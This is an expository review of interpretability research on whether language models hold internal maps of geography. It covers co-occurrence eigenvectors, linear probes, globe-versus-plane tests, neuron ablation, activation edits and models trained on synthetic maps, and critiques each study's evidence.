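Suppose five towns lie one unit apart on a straight road, at positions −2 to 2, and *M* for any two of them is exp(−distance). The entry is 1 for a town with itself, 0.37 for neighbours, 0.14 for towns two units apart, and 0.02 for the two ends of the road. Centring subtracts the average vector from each town's vector, which leaves only the differences between towns. The table gives the patterns that remain, each scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1.

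| Pattern | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Second | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Third | −0.83 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Fourth | 0.37 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The leading pattern rises steadily from one end of the road to the other, although the input contained no coordinates. A linear probe that uses only this pattern fits best when it multiplies the pattern by 1.67, which puts the towns at −1.67, −1.39, 0, 1.39 and 1.67. The order is right and R² is 0.95, but the two towns at each end are too close together. The second pattern separates the middle of the road from its ends, so it doesn't help distinguish left from right. Adding the third pattern makes the positions exact.

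One component is therefore enough for a perfect rank correlation but not for a perfect R². Gurnee and Tegmark saw a similar gap as they gave their probe more principal components, and took it as a sign that the model has its own coordinates. In the example, the gap appears because the leading pattern isn't a straight line.

The leading pattern does not always put the towns in the right order, as it does with five. With nine towns on the same road, half a unit apart, it runs 0, 0.49, 0.86, 1.00, 0.88 from the centre outwards. The last town now seems to lie closer to the centre than its neighbour, and the probe needs the third pattern to put the ends in order. Plotting the first two patterns against each other gives a horseshoe. Karkada and colleagues found the same kind of distortion at the edges, but not the centre, of theoretical two-dimensional grids.

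### Why the patterns are waves

Multiplying the table by a pattern replaces each town's value with a weighted sum of the values around it, in which nearby towns count most. The effect is a blur. If the weights depend only on distance, blurring a sine wave gives a sine wave of the same length, only with a different height. A long wave survives well because neighbouring towns have similar values, while the peaks and troughs of a short wave largely cancel out. The patterns are therefore waves, and the longest have the largest eigenvalues. For *M* = exp(−distance/σ) on an evenly and densely filled line, the eigenvalue of a wave is proportional to

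$$\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k^2}$$

where *k* is larger for shorter waves. Months form a ring, so a whole number of waves has to fit around the year. A road has ends, which shift the wavelengths a little. On a map, the leading waves vary slowly in two directions, so one might rise from west to east and another from south to north.

A probe has to build a straight ramp, the coordinate itself, by adding up such waves. Karkada and colleagues proved a limit on how badly it can do with the first *r* components in *D* dimensions:

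$$\varepsilon^2(r) \le \frac{6}{\pi^2} \left( \left( \frac{r}{V_D} \right)^{1/D} - \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2} \right)^{-1}$$

Here ε² is the share of the variation in position that the best linear readout misses (1 − R²), and $V_D$ is 2 for a line and π for a surface. For large *r* the bound shrinks as $r^{-1/D}$, so halving it takes twice as many components on a line and four times as many on a surface. On a surface, the best linear readout could miss up to 56% of the variation with ten components and up to 12% with a hundred.

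The proof applies to spaces that wrap around, like the calendar year. These are hard for a linear probe because the coordinate jumps where the end meets the start. On the five-town road, which has ends, a single component missed only 5%. The bound also assumes that the leading components are all geographic, but in Llama-2 the first several mainly separated different types of place. Karkada and colleagues checked the predicted rate on the years 1900 to 2020 in Wikipedia embeddings, but not on geographic coordinates.

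When the map is curved, a probe can fail on a continent missing from its training data, as Barenholtz's did. The five towns show how this happens. A probe with a constant term, fitted to the first two patterns using only the towns at −2, −1 and 0, places those three perfectly but puts the towns at 1 and 2 at about −0.4 and −1.3. Its formula fits the part of the curve it was trained on, but beyond that part the predicted positions reverse direction.

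### The 48 states

For geography, Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on the 48 contiguous US states. They computed *M* from nothing but the distances between the states' centres, using an exponential that falls by a factor of *e* every 20 degrees or so, and found its leading patterns numerically. They then compared these with the leading patterns in three sets of representations:

- word embeddings that they made from English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 2.7 billion words of text;
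- vectors from EmbeddingGemma, a small Google model that turns a piece of text into a single vector;
- activations from Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters.

The last two received the prompt "The location of the US state" followed by the name.

In all three, the top patterns varied slowly across the country, much as predicted. For Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues left out the first pattern because it mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York. They also found that word embeddings with fewer dimensions matched the geography better.

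Karkada and colleagues judged the agreement only by eye and give no score for the match. They also chose the constants in the exponential by inspection, though they report that the patterns barely depend on them. A different assumption might have matched as well. If co-occurrence depended on whether two states belong to the same region, such as New England or the South, and on which regions adjoin, the leading patterns would also vary slowly across the map. Telling the two accounts apart would require comparing how well each predicts the counts. They did plot *M* against separation for months and for years, and the exponential fitted well except for each word's entry with itself, but they don't report the same plot for places.

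The assumption fails around the two world wars, which so many Wikipedia articles discuss that the curve of years has kinks there. National borders could distort a map in the same way, but a test using only places in the United States cannot detect this.

### How many regional words fix the map

One might expect a map made from co-occurrences to fall apart if the names no longer appeared together. Karkada and colleagues tried this with months. They set *M* to zero for every pair of months, as though "January" and "February" met only by chance, and kept the rest of the Wikipedia table. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May" when finding the circle because it is also a verb.)

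Other words still carried the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

They explain this with a hidden variable. If every passage of text has a time of year, and each word has a season in which it is most common, then the excess co-occurrence of two words, averaged over the year, depends only on the time between their seasons. Translation symmetry therefore follows without a separate assumption. Each additional seasonal word strengthens the leading waves, whose eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words. Changing the 144 entries that link the twelve months to each other hardly affects these eigenvalues.

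Karkada and colleagues say that a similar argument holds for geography, with location in place of season. Indirect links through regional words could determine the map even if no two place names appeared together. This agrees with Barenholtz's finding that geographic information is spread thinly over a large vocabulary. But the deletion experiment tested only months. An equivalent for places would remove all co-occurrences between place names and check whether the map still appears.

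The result may not carry over neatly to geography, for two reasons. First, the model averages evenly over the year, but English text doesn't cover the world evenly. Local words from a region that few texts mention are rare everywhere else, so their co-occurrence would exceed chance by much more than that of local words the same distance apart in a heavily covered region. Second, the use of "ski" fades gradually with the season, but a regional word such as the name of a currency or a parliament may become much rarer just across a border. If most regional vocabulary behaved like that, the same mathematics would produce leading patterns that mark countries, which are the signals the theory was supposed to improve on.

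### Flat map or globe

If places covered a sphere evenly and co-occurrence depended only on the distance between them, the longest waves would be the three coordinates *x*, *y* and *z* of a point on its surface, by a standard result about waves on a sphere. The theory therefore suggests that the leading components for a whole planet would form a globe. Latitude and longitude would then be harder to read from those components, at least near the 180th meridian.

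jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, fitted linear probes for these three coordinates to activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 70% of the way through the model. The places were those of Gurnee and Tegmark, minus about 7,000 for which the model could not name the country. On a held-out fifth of the rest, the average error was 535 miles (about 860 km) in a straight line through the Earth, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

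The post shows that a globe is decodable, but not that it fits better than a flat map, because it gives no score for a flat map on the same places. It also leaves out places whose country the model couldn't identify, which makes the task easier. A commenter, gabrielrecc, suspected that much simpler models would give a similar result because of statistical associations between the names of nearby places, and the argument from waves supports this.

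Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, did compare shapes. Their method starts from a hypothesis, such as that cities lie on a sphere, and computes the distances that the cities would then have. Multidimensional scaling turns these distances into points, and a linear formula learns to map activations onto the points. The score is the stress, which measures how far the distances between the mapped cities differ from the hypothesised ones on cities held out of the fit:

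$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \left( \|W x_i - W x_j\| - d_{ij} \right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation for a city, *W* is the linear map, and $d_{ij}$ is the hypothesised distance. Tiblias and colleagues report −log *S*, so higher values are better.

The researchers gave three small models prompts that placed people in cities, such as Luke in Boston, William in Toronto and Michael in Cancún, and asked who lives closest to Luke. They read the activation at the last token of Luke's city and tested four hypotheses about the map's shape. The plane treats latitude and longitude as flat coordinates, and the cylinder bends longitude into a circle. The sphere uses straight-line distances through the globe, and the geodesic hypothesis uses great-circle distances over its surface.

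| Model | Sphere | Geodesic | Plane and cylinder | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 | 2.12 | 1.93–2.07 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.14 | 1.98 | 1.77–1.91 | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.95–2.07 | 49% |

The sphere scored best in every model, though by small margins. With natural logarithms, Llama's scores for the sphere and the geodesic version correspond to stresses of about 0.10 and 0.12. The geodesic version was also at a disadvantage. The method allowed only three dimensions, in which no arrangement of points reproduces great-circle distances exactly, so even perfect activations would have left some stress.

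The result means that, among thousands of directions, there are three in which the cities look more like a globe than like the alternatives. It doesn't mean that the activations lie on a sphere. Tiblias and colleagues point out that scores for different shapes tend to cluster, and suggest that a model may hold several valid geometries at once. They used repeated resampling and significance tests to separate close scores on the temporal tasks, which make up most of the study, but for cities they report only the scores.

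In the last column of the table, the models did hardly better than chance. Luke can't be the answer, so random guessing between the other two people would be right half the time. A recognisable globe in a small model's activations evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can compare two distances.

Tiblias and colleagues also intervened on the activations, but only in tasks about dates and times of day. In Llama-3.2-3B, they added random noise to the few directions their method had found, and accuracy fell, even when there were only two such directions. The same noise in random sets of fewer than 100 directions had no detectable effect. This shows that those directions carry information the model needs, but not that the shape matters, because noise would also destroy separate signals in the same directions. Accuracy on the city questions was near 50%, so it would have had little room to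 fall in a similar experiment.

### Does longitude close into a circle?

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested longitude separately. They used Google's text-embedding-004, which returns a vector for a text but doesn't reveal its activations. They subtracted the vectors of a few places at one end of a range from those at the other end, then ranked all the places in between along the resulting axis, without fitting a probe.

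Feuerstein and colleagues divided the world's well-known cities into three stretches and scored the ranking in each with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The score was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, a stretch that crosses the 180th meridian. They conclude that the model may be representing longitude as a circle, and say they are still testing this with a circular projection.

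The Pacific result counts against a plain straight line. On such a line, Auckland and Honolulu would be at opposite ends, Auckland beyond Tokyo and Honolulu beyond New York. For Tokyo, Sydney, Auckland, Honolulu, Los Angeles and New York, the order within each half would be reversed and τ would be only 0.2. But an open horseshoe, whose ends bend towards each other, could give the right order without closing into a loop. The inputs also named each city's country, as in "Manhattan, United States", which would have helped to order the cities by country.

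The theory weakens an earlier argument against a circular representation of longitude, which was that a small neural network read longitude from Llama-2 hardly any better than a linear probe did. A circle that comes from co-occurrence also has shorter waves on top of the longest one, and a linear probe can add them up. For evenly spread longitudes, the highest R² a linear probe can reach is 0.61 with the longest wave alone, 0.76 with two waves, and 0.89 with five. The Llama-2 result therefore rules out little more than a circle without the shorter waves.

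### When distances between activations match distances on the ground

A readable map may still have the wrong distances. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, worked out what it would take for them to be right. First, places and their representations must correspond one to one and continuously, so that a small step on the ground is a small step in activation space. Pure country signals fail this condition, because all French towns would share one representation and crossing the border would be a jump. Second, for nearby places, the cosine similarity of two representations must be a smooth, decreasing function *g* of the squared distance *d*² between the places. Under these conditions,

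$$\text{length of a path in activation space} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{length of the path on the ground}$$

The result concerns paths along the surface that the representations form, not straight lines through activation space. In the five-town example, the straight-line distance between two towns' vectors before centring is $\sqrt{2(1 - e^{-d})}$. This is 1.12 for neighbours and 1.40 for the two ends of the road, even though the ends are four times as far apart as neighbours. Comparing straight-line distances between activations with distances on the globe would therefore make an accurate map look inaccurate.

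The exact exponential fails the second condition. Similarity has to fall gently at first, but exp(−*d*) has a sharp peak at *d* = 0. As a result, the length of the path from one end of the road to the other depends on how many towns lie along it. It is 4.5 with five towns and 7.1 with nine. Keeping only the longest waves rounds off the peak. Modell and colleagues found that they usually had to reduce representations to a few dimensions before distances matched. They thought this was because similarity in a model is richer than any simple distance, but a sharp peak would have a similar effect.

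They tested colours, years and dates, not places. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were too far apart for the distances to fit. Measuring each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when GPT-2 came out, brought the correlation between distances to 0.99. A geographic map could be stretched in the same way, with more room for the places that people write about most. R² for latitude and longitude wouldn't reveal this, because a probe can undo much of the stretching.

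### What context adds

The proofs apply to word embeddings, which give each word a single vector. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns in a language model but have not derived them for such models, and they name the effect of context as the main gap. When Gemma 2 2B received only the name of a month, "May" stayed out of line with the circle through all the layers. When the name followed the words "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer.

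This problem is constant with place names, because many places share a name and many names are split into several tokens. The theory may explain why Llama-2's input embeddings already contain a rough map, but not how the model's layers improve that map.

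## Interventions on the activations that carry location

A probe can succeed even if the model ignores the information the probe reads. Suppose two numbers in an activation both track longitude, but the later layers use only one of them. Ridge regression would give both numbers the same weight, and the probe would score well. The score would not reveal that one of the numbers has no effect, but intervening on each number in turn would.

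Interventions can be ambiguous too. When a probe's direction combines country signals, pushing an activation along it also changes those signals. If the output changes, something in that direction affects it, but that may not be position.

### Space neurons in Llama-2

The multilayer perceptron in each layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has input weights, which it uses to compute one number from the activation, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probe's weights. They then used the weights of the closest matches as probes on the place-name activations, and the results tracked location for every type of place in the data. They called these neurons "space neurons". Because features usually spread over many neurons, Gurnee and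 Tegmark treated a single neuron's accuracy as a lower bound on how well the model represents location, and the probe's accuracy as an approximate upper bound.

To see what the neurons do, they ran the smallest Llama-2 on Wikipedia articles with and without one neuron fixed at zero, and listed the ten passages where the loss rose most. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so an increase of 2 means that this probability fell to about a seventh of what it was.

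Silencing neuron 7573 in layer 20 raised the loss by up to 2.1, and all ten passages were about climate. In seven of them, the next token was a Köppen code, a standard abbreviation for a type of climate. The code was always "Aw" (tropical savanna) or "Am" (tropical monsoon). Six of the seven passages had just described the climate as tropical, so although the neuron could represent latitude, it may only help to turn a description of a climate into its code, which doesn't require knowing where the place is.

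Silencing neuron 7423 in the same layer mostly affected passages about Europe. In five of the ten, the next token was "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. In two more it was "Western" or "Southern", probably the start of "Western Europe" and "Southern Europe". A neuron that encoded only whether a place is in Europe, and not its coordinates, would explain these results.

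These are the most extreme passages for each neuron, and Gurnee and Tegmark give no comparison with silencing other neurons, so the lists don't show how much Llama-2 generally depends on these two neurons. Silencing a neuron also only removes information, so a stronger test would set it to different values and check whether the model's answers change to match, for example from Portugal to Poland. Gurnee and Tegmark did this only for time, using a neuron that correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19", and changing the neuron's value changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried.

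### Pushing cities towards their coordinates

Chen, Gan and colleagues, in *More than Correlation*, intervened on location itself. They used two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and cities from the 100 countries with the most entries in their list. They added a district to each name, as in "London, Ontario", and trained probes to predict the coordinates. They then used the probes to edit the activations, by repeatedly applying

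$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L(f(h_t), y)}{\partial h_t}$$

Here *h* is the activation, *f* is the probe, *y* is the city's true position, and *L* is the probe's error. Each step changes the activation so that the probe's prediction moves closer to the true position. Reversing the sign moves it farther away.

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last-layer activations, then edited an earlier layer to shift the city's predicted coordinates. The classifier's accuracy rose when they shifted the predictions towards the true coordinates and fell when they shifted them away. Random noise made no difference. When they shifted Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for South American countries and fell for Asian ones, but its answer was still Japan.

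This classifier is a second probe, separate from the language model, so the result shows that the edit persists through the later layers, not that GPT-Neo uses it. Edits towards the true coordinates also add outside information, because the researchers looked those coordinates up. That information could help the classifier even if GPT-Neo never used location. The noise doesn't control for this, since it doesn't contain the true coordinates.

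In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the model's own output. They gave GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and applied 80 editing steps to the layer 12 activation at the name's last token. The table shows how the model's predictions changed. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

| Measure | Pushed towards true position | Pushed away |
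|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Correct country among top five | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Average logit of correct country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The improvement was statistically significant, so it probably wasn't zero, but it amounted to only two answers in a thousand. Chen and colleagues suggest it was this small because the model was already close to its best. But pushing the activations away from the correct position brought accuracy down to almost zero, so accuracy must have started at about 50%, which left plenty of room to improve. If GPT-Neo worked out the country from the position that the probe reads, correcting that position should have fixed more answers, unless most of the errors had some other cause.

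The large drop is hard to interpret because the two edits differ so much in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the error by a fixed proportion, shrinking it if the step is towards the truth and enlarging it if the step is away. At 5% per step, 80 steps towards the truth leave less than 2% of the error, while 80 steps away multiply it by 50, so a prediction that started 3 degrees off would end up 150 degrees off. By then the activation may be so unlike what the later layers normally receive that they would fail at almost any task.

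A random edit of the same size would test for this. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which is about switching a model from one language to another, uses random vectors scaled to the length of the real edit as this control. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the direction under study, so any damage it does must be due to its size. Chen and colleagues report a noise control for the country classifier but not for next-word prediction, where the large drop occurred.

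### How country signals can imitate a map

Chen and colleagues took the Tokyo experiment as evidence that the model has a spatial world model and doesn't just memorise its training data. But a model with only country signals could behave the same way. Suppose an activation contains one signal for each of four countries, and a linear probe for longitude weights each signal by its country's longitude. The activation for Tokyo starts with a Japan signal of 1, and the edit moves it along the probe's weights until the probe's output is −60, the longitude of Argentina.

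| Country | Longitude (probe weight) | Signal before | Signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 140 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Germany | 10 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Argentina | −60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| United States | −100 | 0 | 0.60 |

The edit strengthens the signals for western countries and weakens those for eastern ones, as in the real experiment, although nothing in this model represents which countries are neighbours. Because it changes each signal in proportion to the country's longitude, the United States even gets a stronger signal than Argentina. Asking a model which country a city is in is therefore a poor way to test whether the model has a map.

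### What the model's success depends on

One of Williams's two objections to the study by Chen and colleagues is about how to measure success. DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo learned only to predict text, so Williams would judge them by whether they give high probability to likely words, not by whether their answers are true. Models also trained on human ratings are different, because raters can reward true answers. The choice probably matters little in this experiment, since a city's true country is usually also the most likely continuation.

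The more serious objection is that Chen and colleagues edited the activations only with respect to the real map. To show that a model relies on a match with the world, researchers would also have to edit the same layer to match word statistics more closely, and compare how much each edit improves the model's predictions. This requires cases where the map and the word statistics differ. Williams suggests that text may link Australia more strongly with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. For distance, researchers could use London and New York, which writers often mention together although an ocean separates them. An edit towards the map would move the two cities' activations apart, while an edit towards word statistics would bring them together.

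Williams also notes that a map depends on relations between activations, so researchers need to show that the model responds to those relations. His main example is a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They found a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other prompts could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37% of cases. However, a model could use the relation between a country and its capital without representing distance or direction.

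### Editing longitude as a number

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited several kinds of numeric fact in Llama-2 models, including latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked the model for the values for 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions such as "What is the latitude of Küsnacht?" They then used partial least squares regression to look for directions in the activations that varied with the model's answers. Fitting to the model's answers rather than the true values suits a study of how the model uses its representations, because the directions then have to account for the model's mistakes too.

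Next, they pushed the activations of 100 other people or places along one direction at a time and asked again. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once, because later layers can partly undo an edit made in only one place. They scored each property by the rank correlation between the size of the push and the number in the answer. For Llama-2-13B, the correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

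Elevation was by far the hardest property to predict from the activations, with an R² of 0.43, while the others, including longitude, all reached at least 0.79. Yet elevation was one of the easiest properties to edit, while longitude was hard to edit. A high probe score evidently doesn't guarantee that editing along the same directions gives much control over the answers.

The edits also changed answers about other properties. In Llama-2-13B, the average correlation for these side effects was 0.58, slightly higher than for the effect of the longitude edits on longitude itself. Some side effects make sense, since people born later also tend to die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some directions represent the size of numbers in general. If so, pushing along them could raise a longitude answer without changing the model's representation of where the place is. Their population results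 fit this suspicion. When they edited activations to increase the population of Zittau, a German town, the model answered 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, the familiar populations of China and the world.

The weak result for longitude doesn't rule out an internal map. Heinzerling and Inui think edits along a single direction are probably too simple, because predicting each property takes several directions. Longitude also jumps from 180° to −180° at the 180th meridian. If the activations lie on a curved surface, as the theory of co-occurrence suggests, moving them in a straight line would soon take them off it.

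### Steering objects and countries

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, had more success with positions that the prompt describes, which the model doesn't need to recall from training. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and derived a direction in activation space for each of six spatial relations. They then asked the model where the object was and added one of these directions at the final token before the answer.

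The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 trials, or 74%. The rate was 100% for above, below and left, 79% for right, 62% for in front and 5% for behind. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it takes several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind" had the lowest rate.

Damage from an oversized edit is less of a worry here, since a damaged model would be unlikely to produce the intended direction every time. But Tehenan and colleagues edited the activation at the final token, which the model uses to predict the next word, so the added vector might make the word "left" more likely without changing where the model represents the object. If the edit had moved the cup to the left of the table in the model's representation, the model should also output that the table is to the right of the cup. They tested only the relation they had steered.

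*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) describes a method for steering a model's writing towards a particular country. It subtracts the average activation for sentences with a Western setting from the average for sentences about that country, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes. The paper tests the method by comparing how often a judge attributes the text to that country with how often this happens when random directions are added instead. This test can show that a country signal affects what a model writes, but not that the model's representations of countries are arranged like a map.

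Sparse autoencoders offer another way to find features to edit, but a feature that responds to place names does not necessarily represent location. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) shows a feature that responds most strongly to "Toronto", "Chicago", "Atlanta", "Mumbai" and "Denver". Increasing its activation might make a model more likely to mention a city, but there is no reason to expect it to change where the model places that city.

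### Moving one city

A better test would move one city and check whether the model's answers to several different questions change together. Suppose a researcher edited the activation for "Denver" until a probe placed the city 20 degrees further east, near Cincinnati. If the model computed its answers from that position, they should change to match it.

| Question | Real map | Edited map |
|---|---|---|
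| Distance from Denver to Chicago | 1,480 km | 330 km |
| Distance from Denver to Los Angeles | 1,340 km | 3,010 km |
| Direction from Chicago to Denver | West | Southeast |
| Is Denver closer to Salt Lake City or Cincinnati? | Salt Lake City | Cincinnati |
| Country | United States | United States |
| Distance from Chicago to Los Angeles | 2,800 km | 2,800 km |

Researchers should score the model's answers against the edited map. Chen and colleagues scored answers against real geography, which would make a perfectly successful edit look like damage, because every answer that changed as intended would count as an error. The answers for the country and for the distance from Chicago to Los Angeles should stay the same, which would help to distinguish an edit that moved the city from one that damaged the model.

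If the model had memorised distances as separate facts, its answers would probably not all change to match Denver's new position. A signal for the Midwest could still produce most of the changes, so the researcher should also move Denver a few degrees at a time. The distances should change steadily if the model uses a continuous map, but jump if it uses regional signals. Random edits of the same size would show how much editing alone disrupts the answers, and edits based on co-occurrence would test Williams's alternative.

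Heinzerling and Inui leave a similar question about time open. They ask whether a model correctly says who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper, when the two are in the right order along the birth-year direction, and gets it wrong when they aren't.

The Denver experiment requires a model that already answers such questions well without being edited. The small models that Tiblias and colleagues tested were barely better than chance at choosing the closer of two cities, so they would be poor candidates, no matter how clearly the globe appears in their activations.

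## Models trained on maps whose coordinates are known

Researchers don't know what information about each place was in the training data of a model such as Llama-2. They can avoid this problem by writing the training text themselves. They choose a map, give every place a meaningless name, generate statements about how the places relate, and train a model on those statements. The names don't suggest a language or country, and the text doesn't mention climates, currencies or football teams from which a model could infer where a place is.

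The researchers also control how often two places appear together. In the artificial texts of Avery and colleagues, most word-vector methods recovered a map only when nearby places shared more sentences than distant ones. If researchers pick the pairs at random, a model has to learn the map from the content of the statements. This removes the usual associations found in natural text, but some weak ones remain, since a remote place will appear with larger distances than a central one. Researchers can also add a new place and calculate the correct answer to every question about it.

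### Seven tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used the coordinates of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Park multiplied longitude and latitude by ten to place each city on a flat map, with Boston at about (−711, 424) and Seattle at (−1223, 476), a distance of 515. Each city's name was a random number. The small models, with six layers and 128 numbers per activation, read lines such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769` one character at a time. The text never included a city's coordinates.

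Unlike the Earth, this map has an edge at the 180th meridian. Park chose a flat map partly because a linear probe can read one easily.

Park generated a million lines for each of seven tasks and first trained a separate model on each task. The table's last column describes how the cities' activations looked when plotted along their leading principal components.

| Task | Question | Shape of the activations |
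|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Is a city inside the outline of a group of others? | Diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | How long is the boundary through several cities? | Roughly a sheet |
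| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | None (the model failed to learn the task) |

For every task except crossing, a linear probe eventually recovered the coordinates with an R² close to 1. Park warns that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for". The probe is fitted only to find directions that match the map, so it can succeed equally well whether the representations form a sheet or a tangle of threads.

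A probe can also score well when the task doesn't determine the map's orientation or proportions. Rotating or mirroring the whole map leaves every distance the same, so a model trained on distances can't learn which way is north. Stretching the map from east to west doesn't change any answer in the inside task. A linear probe reverses all these distortions because it is fitted to the true coordinates. A high R² therefore doesn't show that a model has the right proportions, even when the experimenter controls all the training text.

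To compare models without a probe, Park used centred kernel alignment. For each model, one builds a table of the similarities between all pairs of cities' activations. If *K* and *L* are the tables for two models, after centring, the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional, and rotating a model's activations makes no difference. Between models trained on different single tasks it was as low as 0.48, even leaving out crossing, and the distance model was the least like the others.

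When Park trained each model on two tasks, all the scores rose above 0.84, even between models with no task in common. The crossing task, which had failed alone, succeeded when paired with any other task. Park suggests that the other task supplies a map that crossing can build on. If so, the model uses the map it contains, but Park didn't intervene on the activations to check. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the leading principal components looked like a world map even without a probe.

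Park takes this as partial evidence for one explanation of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different neural networks develop increasingly similar representations. The explanation is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a single task. Park calls the evidence partial because all the models had the same architecture.

### Adding Atlantis

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, scattered around 35°N, 35°W, and called the region Atlantis. Park wanted to add these cities to the model trained on all seven tasks by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The new cities don't change the correct answer to any question the model has already learned.

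In each run, Park fine-tuned the model on 100,000 lines from one task, each naming at least one Atlantis city. The data also included some old lines to limit forgetting. Park then asked about Atlantis in all seven tasks. For tasks with numerical answers, the score was

$$\frac{\log(\text{error before} \,/\, \text{error after})}{\log(\text{error before} \,/\, \text{error on ordinary cities})}$$

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means that the model handles Atlantis as well as it handles other cities. If the error is 1,000 before fine-tuning, 100 afterwards and 10 for ordinary cities, the score is 0.5.

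Fine-tuning on angles helped the model answer questions about Atlantis in every task, but fine-tuning on distances helped only with distance questions. The distance data contained enough information to locate the new cities, because each Atlantis city appeared in about a thousand lines, and distances to three known cities that aren't in a straight line fix a position on a flat map.

Fine-tuning on two tasks didn't solve the problem. When one of the tasks was distance, the model often did worse than a model fine-tuned on only the better of the two. Park also fitted a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. The probe placed them fairly well after the model was fine-tuned on angle and compass, but failed completely after fine-tuning on distance and perimeter. Across all the pairs, errors were nearly ten times larger when distance was one of the tasks.

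When Park included Atlantis from the start of training, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others, so the mid-ocean location did not cause the problem. The same problem with distance occurred in a model with about four times as many parameters, so the small size of the original model probably wasn't the cause either.

Park hypothesizes that fine-tuning on distance stores the new cities in directions of the activations that the other tasks don't use. He calls distance a "divergent" task, meaning one whose activations differ from those of other tasks when a model learns it alone, and suggests treating divergence as a warning sign. But distance is the only divergent task in the study, so it is hard to tell whether divergence or something else about distance causes the failure. Park describes the findings as correlational and doesn't identify a mechanism.

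### Supplying the true coordinates

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used the same world to test whether a better map makes a model better at a new task. They divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world. After the initial training, they fine-tuned each model to give the signed angle between two lines, each joining two cities. All four cities in a training question came from the same group, while the test questions mixed the groups. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct, so random guessing would score about 0.06.

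The 278 models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They ended their initial training with nearly the same loss, but their scores on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most models did well on new questions within one group, whether or not they could answer the mixed ones.

In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park gave models each city's true coordinates directly. A learned linear formula turned the two coordinates into 128 numbers, which they added to the activation at the last character of the city's name, before every layer except the first. They did this during both initial training and fine-tuning. As a control, they gave other models the same coordinates shuffled among the cities.

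| Coordinates supplied | Accuracy within groups | Accuracy on mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| True | 0.97 | 0.90 |

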